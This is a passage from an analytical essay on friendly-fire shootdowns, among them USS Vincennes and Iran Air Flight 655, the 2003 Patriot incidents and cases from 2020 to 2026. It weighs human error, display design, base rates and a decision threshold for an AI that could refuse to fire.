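Airliners answer IFF queries in Mode III, and military aircraft can also answer in Mode II. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760, throughout its flight. But at about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw, on a separate display, a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the circuit, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside Flight 655's symbol on the big screen. The code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had set his equipment to collect replies from the airfield, and he left it on that setting for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.

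In the same minute one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room. At 06:51 the air-warfare officer beside Captain William Rogers told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, that the ship would fire on the aircraft at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but said to warn it first. Another officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because it was sending out none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter.

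Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, the last of them from the frigate USS Sides. Cox counts seven and three. The Navy had briefed crews that airliners would not answer on the military frequency, and some of the warnings there were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The cruiser's warnings on the civilian frequency gave a course and speed but not the transponder code, so a pilot could not be sure they were meant for him. Only the warning from the Sides included the code. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing and talking to two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency.

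The airliner was 15 miles from the ship, at 11,000 feet and still climbing. Soon afterwards a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began calling out that it was descending. Rogers now believed that an F-14 was diving towards his ship and gaining speed. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and well inside its air corridor.

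### What the Stark had changed

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that commanders had received revised rules of engagement because of the attack on the Stark. These rules, which applied to Rogers, stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. In September 1987 a notice warned airlines that aircraft that ignored American challenges might be at risk.

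It also affected what the crew expected. The Stark is one of sixteen grounds Fogarty lists for Rogers's decision. The others include a warning of attacks over the 4 July weekend and the fighters Iran had sent up during a battle with the US Navy in April. F-14s had also recently arrived at Bandar Abbas.

Some of the pressure to fire predated the attack on the Stark. An order dated September 1986 told crews that a suicide attack was the most serious threat, and that it would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. Anyone who took this literally could never be reassured by how an aircraft behaved, and a machine programmed to follow it would have almost no evidence on which to refuse to fire.

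The largest change was in the default action in case of doubt, which moved from holding fire towards firing because of the attack on the Stark that killed 37 people. Moncrief, on the Stark, had treated an approaching fighter as harmless until something showed otherwise. After the Vincennes mistakenly killed 290 people, Crowe defended Rogers by reversing the burden of proof, saying the captain had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise. The proof never came."

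Captains could also compare what happened to the officers involved in the two incidents. The Stark's captain and Moncrief had to leave the Navy. After the Vincennes, Fogarty recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent the air-warfare officer a private letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. An ambitious officer might reasonably conclude that failing to fire on a real attacker would hurt his career more than firing on a harmless aircraft.

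### Correct data, wrong reports

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. To explain why the crew reported something else, he called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. On this account, the crew first misidentified the airliner as an F-14, and that error led them to believe it was descending. The petty officer thought the officer in the air-warfare coordinator's seat was weak, so he broke in with his own reports whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without looking at the figures on his own console, and later testified that "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted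 to people".

The crew's recollections give some support for this. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which Flight 655 had passed while climbing. It was next at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. But the investigators took these statements days later, so they may reflect how memories changed afterwards rather than what anyone misread at the time.

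In *Machine Failing*, Ding thinks the designers share the blame. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. Operators could read it on small displays, but to tell whether an aircraft was climbing they had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on warships in the Vietnam War. He argued fiercely for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, but did not get one. By his account, RCA wrote a specification and the Navy responded in a single meeting of a few hours. Sea trials did little to expose the problem because crews could often guess when a test threat would appear and from where. Ding adds that the official report never mentions RCA.

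The Navy's recommendations partly support him. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty recommended that the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented the mistake over the F-14 code. Both of the false reports that reached Rogers therefore involved a weakness in the displays. Crist objected that a quick look at the console would have shown the altitude increasing. Seeing a trend takes two readings, though, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Even so, a better display would have helped only if the officer looked at it, and this officer had decided to trust people instead.

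A third explanation is that the crew correctly read the data for the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes and the frigate Sides shared radar tracks over a data link, and early in the flight Aegis replaced the Vincennes's track number for the airliner, 4474, with the Sides's number, 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Ding relays a similar reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway and argues that the system should have alerted operators when it changed a track number.

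Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the link. Yet his own timeline shows an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and getting an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never went much above 380. The match in speed is hard to dismiss, but it does not by itself explain the lower altitudes people remembered, because the distant aircraft was then at 11,900 feet. If Cox is right, at least one report that sounded like panic accurately described the wrong aircraft.

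### The fight under the flight path

Other officers in the Gulf thought that Rogers had created the danger. Cox writes that Rogers had a reputation for aggression, lobbied for a more active role and took his ship 50 miles off its station towards the speedboats. The squadron commander ordered him back, though in Fogarty's timeline the same commander had first sent the Vincennes north to investigate. When the helicopter reported gunfire, Rogers turned round again at full speed and followed the boats into Iranian waters. In Cox's view, the gunfire was probably a warning, and the boats were not attacking merchant ships at the time. Less, who gave permission to fire on the boats, did not know that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

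The rules allowed pursuit into Iranian waters only if the hostile force remained an imminent threat. Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied them correctly, because two of the boats had turned towards his ship. Cox says that Rogers broke standing orders. The public could not judge this in 1988, because the released version of Fogarty's report left out the entry into Iranian waters and Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters. Crowe later admitted that this was wrong.

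The fight with the boats produced much of the evidence against the airliner. It gave Iran a reason to send fighters, and it occupied Rogers, so he relied on others to tell him what was happening in the air. It also took the ship to within a mile of the centre of the airway. Crowe counted the aircraft's course, straight at the Vincennes, among the problems that the captain could not discount, but almost any airliner on that route would have headed towards a ship in that position. A machine that could refuse only the missile launch could not have intervened until the last step. Refusing the pursuit half an hour earlier would probably have saved everyone aboard Flight 655 and, if Cox is right about the boats, would have done little harm.

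### A human decision

People made the decisions that led the Vincennes to shoot down the airliner, though debates about autonomous weapons often treat the case as if Aegis had acted by itself. People labelled the aircraft "assumed enemy" and tagged it as an F-14, an admiral approved the engagement, and the captain turned the key. Aegis did have a rule for labelling unidentified aircraft as enemies, but it applied only to those flying faster than 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

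The crew struggled to make the system fire. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times, but the requests failed because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the system required him to select a weapon first.

The shootdown was a wrongful engagement but not wrongful compliance, because the launchers could not judge the order. The case is relevant to AI because accurate measurements became a false report, and an AI that gets its information from people would receive the false report too. It does not show that automation fires too readily.

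### What a refusing machine would have seen

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. A machine able to refuse could have been built to rely only on that data, and we can use the refusal threshold to test whether it would have held fire. If a successful attack would have killed 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and a mistake would kill 290 people, the machine should refuse when the chance that the aircraft is an airliner exceeds 37/327, or about 11%.

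Ten airline flights were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas that day. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, and in early June pairs of fighters had flown nearly two a day. That suggests starting odds of about 3 to 10 that any given departure was a fighter. The remaining figures are invented. If the battle made a fighter ten times more likely, and an attacker is twice as likely as an airliner to ignore warnings, the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of a fighter. Suppose also that an airliner is five times more likely than an attacker to climb steadily, while an attacker is five times more likely to descend and ten times more likely to transmit an F-14 code.

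| Information given to the machine | Odds, fighter to airliner | Chance of an airliner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, no F-14 code (the ship's data) | 1.2 to 1 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Climbing, F-14 code | 12 to 1 | 0.08 | Fire |
| Descending, no F-14 code | 30 to 1 | 0.03 | Fire |
| Descending, F-14 code (what Rogers heard) | 300 to 1 | 0.003 | Fire |

With the ship's own data the machine refuses by a wide margin, but either error alone is enough to make it fire. Of Rogers's superiors, Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision. On these figures Crowe is right as long as everyone accepts the F-14 code. The last row exaggerates the case for firing because it treats the two reports as independent, when the first may well have led the crew to believe the second.

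The machine's refusal to fire is less certain than the first row suggests. If the battle made a fighter a hundred times more likely instead of ten, the chance that the aircraft is an airliner falls to 0.08, and the machine fires even with perfectly accurate data. That assumption is not absurd, since eleven Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during the April battle. But the calculation also treats every fighter as an attacker that will hit the ship, when most were on patrol and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. Allowing for that would make refusal the better choice over a wider range of assumptions.

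The machine's judgment would depend a good deal on the records it had learned from. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A system trained on that log would learn that an aircraft worth challenging is almost never an airliner, even though at least 1,775 airline flights crossed the area in a single week. The crews had no reason to challenge most of those flights.

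Some of the crew of the Sides, which had a less capable radar than the Vincennes, correctly identified the aircraft as a regular airline flight. Their captain, David Carlson, saw it climbing, noticed that it gave off no fighter's radar signals, and turned his attention elsewhere. Cox says that Carlson took it for an airliner. Fogarty says only that he judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and because F-14s were poor at attacking ships. In both accounts, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the cruiser had better information. A refusing machine on the Vincennes would have needed to report aloud why the target was doubtful, giving the altitude and the transponder code, while Rogers still had time to listen. He could still have overridden it, and might well have done so, since his most trusted officer was telling him that an F-14 was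 diving at the ship.

To train crews for such cases, Fogarty also suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the correct codes, close to others simulating attackers. The same exercise would show how often a refusing machine mistook one for the other, which a test against attackers alone cannot do.

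## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's software labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews believed it. Within eleven days Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The false reports came from the software, whereas on the Vincennes people had misreported accurate data from the ship.

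The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and noted that the batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Crews typically engaged both kinds of missile in automatic mode and aircraft only manually, so mislabelling an aircraft as a missile could change the default from manual to automatic engagement.

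### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The interceptor hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

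The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based them on the many types in service worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its own runway. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a US Central Command spokesperson listed the weapons Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait, none of which was an anti-radiation missile.

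The IFF query added little as a second check because the software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the same missing reply counted twice. The Tornado most likely failed to reply because its transponder had lost power, and the crew had no warning of the failure. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

A simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013) concludes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

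Early accounts suggested the airmen were at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that they had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft, and other accounts said they had left their transponder off. The inquiry found that the navigator had not switched it off and that the aircraft had kept to the published speeds and heights. The inquiry criticised the procedures, which took no account of where the Patriots were.

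It is less clear whether the Patriot crew could have waited. The British inquiry gives them about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives them less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different things. The inquiry believed that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little of that training on false alarms. Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody was disciplined.

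An AI able to refuse would have seen the same symbol and received no transponder reply either. It could have done better only if somebody had told it which missiles Iraq had and how often friendly transponders fail, or had programmed it to use the whole minute before deciding.

### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one and fired a missile that damaged it. AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties.

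According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the Patriot's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. This may reverse the order of events. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, recalled in an account kept by the AI Incident Database that everybody there mistook the American missile for a mortar attack.

A person made this decision in self-defence and on one sign of hostility, much as the Patriot crew had decided to shoot at the Tornado. The sign was weak evidence, because about 60 Patriot units were in the region and their radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft, as pilots complained in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Pilots may therefore shoot back at a defence system that often treats friendly aircraft as targets, and a count of the system's wrongful engagements leaves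 out this risk.

The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile, which is what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were facing. The missile wrecked a radar and hurt nobody. If that is typical, refusing to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile does much less harm than refusing to fire at a ballistic missile heading for a barracks, although losing a radar leaves everyone it protects exposed until the Army replaces it.

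### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before firing, so some units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could still detect, classify and select targets to engage, but no interceptor could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it too, and its crew concluded that it was heading for them, with each report making the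 other units more confident that it was a missile.

The officer directing the battle at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The software had already selected the target, so the system fired two interceptors as soon as a launcher was ready, killing White.

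The precaution failed because the officer treated bringing a launcher to ready as a step before the decision to fire, when it was the only condition still missing for the system to fire. Standby had blocked every shot, but the default action was still to fire. The crew therefore could not get ready to shoot without shooting, which left no chance to reconsider. In semi-automatic mode, the system would have waited for an order even with the launcher ready. An AI that can refuse to fire would need the same separation between readying the launcher and firing it. If its refusal only disables the launcher, a person who re-enables it for some other reason may overrule the refusal without meaning to.

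The official account differs in some details. The Post's summary says the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says instead that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which fits Hawley's version, and that soldiers broke the proper procedures for doing so.

Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command held that the crews mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor, finding no missile there, locked on to the nearby F/A-18 with its own seeker. The physicist Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposes that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile. If Hawley or Postol is right, the agreement between the batteries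 was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because one source of interference could have misled both. The question may never be settled, since none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*.

The operators could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, a judgment Hawley regards as hindsight. White's father told reporters that less than ten seconds passed between the launch and the hit. Central Command decided against any discipline.

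Riggs's sources told him that pressing one tab would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. Ten seconds is enough time for software to check this automatically, though the check would not catch the error if the false track came with a false speed.

About 100 miles to the south, another crew saw White's wingman, in a second F/A-18, reclassified from an unknown contact to an enemy missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire, and the pilot survived. These details come from unnamed Army sources. If they are accurate, this was the closest anyone in the episode came to correctly refusing an order, and it depended on the crew having more time than the one at the front.

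The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot White down showed fifteen tracks labelled as missiles. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so the decision was right. But the crew would also have held fire if one of the tracks had been a real missile, because they had gone from believing the system's labels to ignoring them.

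### Two in 41,000 and two in eleven

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots shot down two of them, or one in every 20,500. But the Patriots engaged only eleven targets, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were wrongful. Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate per flight made a large share of the engagements wrongful.

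A short calculation shows how the base rate affects the decision to fire. Let F be the number of friendly flights and T the number of enemy missiles. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the system is to label a real missile as a missile than to give a friendly aircraft that label. The odds that something labelled a missile is really a friend are then

F / (T × L).

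The refusal threshold, Cr/(Cr + Cw), can also be written as odds, which are simply Cr to Cw. Firing is therefore the better choice if F / (T × L) is less than Cr / Cw, or in other words if

L > (F / T) × (Cw / Cr).

In Iraq, F/T was 41,000/9, or about 4,556, which the Board rounds to 4,000 to 1. If the system recognised all nine missiles, L was 20,500. The odds that a target it engaged was a friend were then 0.22, or two to nine, which matches what happened.

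Suppose a missile kills 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, and mistakenly shooting down an aircraft kills either two airmen or the 290 people aboard an airliner. For comparison, imagine a mass attack in which an enemy fires 300 missiles while 1,000 friendly aircraft are flying.

| Situation | Friendly flights per missile | Refusal threshold | Evidence (L) needed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003, two-seat jet | 4,556 | 0.93 | 325 |
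| Iraq 2003, airliner | 4,556 | 0.09 | 47,000 |
| Mass attack, two-seat jet | 3.3 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Mass attack, airliner | 3.3 | 0.09 | 35 |

The refusal threshold depends only on the harm each error does, so it is the same in Iraq as in the mass attack, but the evidence needed to get below it differs. When threats are rare, the system needs very strong evidence before it fires, and the Patriot's figure of 20,500 would not have been enough if the aircraft at risk had been airliners. In the mass attack the figure is below 1, so firing is the better choice even when the evidence slightly favours a friendly jet. An air force would not accept that, so it would have to keep its own aircraft out of the area.

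An 18% chance of error is far below the first row's threshold of 0.93, so a machine using only the average error rate would have fired at all eleven targets, and by the count of deaths that would have been the right choice. Most missiles miss, however. If only one in ten would have killed 28 people, the average loss is 2.8 lives and the threshold drops to 0.58, which is still well above 18%. The crews in 2003 therefore needed a better estimate of q (the probability that the engagement is wrong) for each target more than they needed a more cautious threshold.

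The target's label alone would have helped an AI decide whether to refuse. Of the ten targets engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only one engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish a rate, but an AI that kept separate records for the two labels would have recorded no real Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. Refusing to fire at an anti-radiation missile would also have risked less harm than refusing to fire at a ballistic missile. If an anti-radiation missile kills half a person on average (an invented figure), the AI should refuse to fire when the probability that the target is a two-seat jet exceeds 0.2.

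Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, a missing IFF reply was also poor grounds for calling a target hostile. If one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights in the war and only nine missiles, so a silent target would have been about 45 times more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

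The 18% figure also leaves out the shots that crews did not take. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, then about 96% of all missile alarms were false, and the share fell to 18% among engagements mostly because people held fire. Shooting at most of these tracks would only have wasted interceptors, because there was no aircraft there. Testing a refusing AI only on the eleven engagements would not measure how well it holds fire on false tracks.

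Two shootdowns are too few to establish the error rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be half or double what the war suggests. Many of the 41,000 flights may also never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Board estimates that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The figure of one shootdown per 20,500 flights is therefore only a rough guide to how well the software could tell a jet from a missile, though none of this changes the 18% figure.

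### A mode designed for nuclear war

The Patriot took its automatic mode from Safeguard. Friendly aircraft were never a problem for Safeguard because it was designed to fight where F is practically zero, and in a war so destructive that its designers could accept almost any risk of error. Hawley's chief complaint about the Patriot's version is that it was nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement once it had begun.

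Before the Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley had worked on studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. Several near misses were reported in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army came home proud of the system and, in his view, complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble, which he says had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own predictions, but the Defense Science Board also judged that largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

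Hawley is just as critical of how the Army prepared its crews. After 1991 it cut their training and gave the job to less experienced people. He quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. A crew could pass every test by carrying out a routine quickly, without having to doubt the label on the screen. Hawley does not blame the soldiers, who did what they had learned to do. But he concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

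The same could happen with an AI that can refuse orders. If it is right nearly every time, its operators may stop checking it, and will then approve its errors of both kinds.

The Board called for "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. It reasoned that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq had fired only a handful of missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying. But more human control would not have been enough by itself. People approved the shot at the Tornado, and a person ordered the launch of the interceptors at White. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 had time and looked at the data, and giving operators a veto does not give them more time or ensure that they check the data.

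### The missiles that did no damage

The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage or killed anyone in the coalition. The Board counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the Patriot with undoubtedly saving many lives. The first intercept, on 20 March, protected a camp with about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

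This record has limits, partly because the Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, which made them easier to hit. *Patriot hype, Patriot reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, who counted 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's history of the war, so most were not intercepted. According to Arms Control Today, the Patriots did not engage six missiles because of where they were going to land, which is what a well-designed system should do. Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* finds that the Army did not fully explain the remaining cases.

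Even so, the Patriots probably saved more people than they killed. If each of the nine missiles would have killed 2.8 people on average, as assumed above, the Patriots saved about 25 people and killed three. This is a strong argument against switching the system off, but a much weaker one against a short delay, which might have saved the Tornado's crew without letting any of the nine missiles through.

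### What changed afterwards

After White's death, a new rule required the Air Force to authorise every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the rule was still in force. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out in that war how many the restriction would have let through.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft's IFF be checked in the air after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The American Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a pilot whose transponder had failed without his knowledge.

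The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that, like standby, it prevents automatic shots, but it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. A launcher can therefore be ready without firing, which removes the ambiguity that led to White's death. The Army had also accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements by themselves, so it tried out a larger command post to give Patriot battalions a better picture of the air.

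Training improved less. Crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that courses had not become much longer. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, he again saw "all-too-frequent" simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's head of operational testing later judged that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Other American air defences have had trouble with friendly fire too. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how a Navy cruiser shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in 2024.

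Weapon Safe also shifts the risk towards the opposite error, letting a real missile through. Requiring the crew to approve every shot suits a war with 4,556 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Under the mass attack in the table, the crew would have to approve 300 shots, perhaps within a few minutes, and any missile they did not get to would go through. Somebody would have to notice that the base rate had changed and return the system to automatic with the first missiles already in the air.

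## Does urgency push people and machines toward firing?

Urgency does not always make people fire, so these cases don't show that it would make an AI fire. The crews that shot down Flight 655 in 1988 and the Tornado in 2003 both believed that something was about to hit them. But the crew of the USS Stark never fired a weapon, even though a fighter was closing on them with its radar locked on.

"Urgency" is a loose name for four conditions that tend to occur together. A short deadline leaves too little time for checking. A recent attack raises the crew's estimate of the threat. The default may be to fire when time runs out. The crew may have trained mainly for heavy attacks, in which nearly everything on the screen is hostile. Any one of these could cause a wrongful engagement on its own, and each needs a different remedy.

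| Proposed cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A short deadline cuts off checking | Crews with less time skip more checks and make more errors | Crews skip the same checks when they have time |
| A recent attack raises the expected threat | Crews call the same radar track hostile more often after an attack | Their judgement of the track stays the same |
| The default action is to fire | With equal time and evidence, crews fire more often when silence counts as consent | They fire equally often under either default |
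| Training stresses heavy attack | Crews that practise with mixed traffic fire on fewer friendly aircraft | Both kinds of training lead to the same errors |

The effect of a recent attack is the hardest to judge because it is partly justified. If an enemy attacked this morning, another attack this afternoon is more likely, so q, the probability that an engagement is wrong, should fall. The crew makes a mistake if it lowers q further than the evidence warrants. It also makes a mistake if fear leads it to accept a higher risk of killing the wrong people, when the harm that each error would do has not changed.

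### Shootdowns since 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq and expected retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar. This put its bearings out by about 107 degrees, so an airliner that had just taken off from Tehran's main airport seemed to be coming from somewhere else. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre, and he fired without the approval that his rules required. A Guard commander said the man had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which had many citizens and residents aboard, found no evidence of a deliberate plot but complained that Iran had offered little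 proof of its account.

The rules in this case told the operator to hold fire if he could not reach his superiors. This safe default failed because nothing in the launcher enforced it.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, a few hours after its carrier group first bombed the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the jet, a tanker approaching the carrier to land, for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. About a minute later, a second missile from the cruiser missed another F/A-18, passing one or two plane lengths behind it.

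The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not list time pressure among the causes. The causes it gives include too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors who could have challenged the captain's decision did not do so firmly enough. The full investigation, as TWZ reports it, found the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. If this account is right, the crew had time for a check, at least before the second shot.

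Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, two days into the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Neither government named the unit that fired, as Jennings (2026) noted at the time in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*, though many readers assumed it was a ground battery. Later reports, which Ryan summarises in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace.

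The sources for that version are anonymous. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait at very low altitude, and the resulting confusion had led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15s. They had strong reasons to exaggerate. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still described the report of a lone Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated, and no published investigation has established the cause.

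Whether a short deadline explains the firing depends on which version is true. A ground battery facing a ballistic missile may have less than a minute to decide. A fighter pilot chasing slow drones can usually fly closer and look, so if a Kuwaiti pilot fired all three missiles, a short deadline is a poor explanation and the expectation of Iranian aircraft is a better one.

The pattern has continued. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that, after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area, an American aircraft mistakenly targeted another, whose pilot ejected on 4 December 2026. The finding is preliminary, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

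In all of these cases, the people who fired had just come under attack or were expecting one. The cases provide much less evidence about deadlines, defaults or training, which vary from one case to the next.

### Experiments on stress and advice

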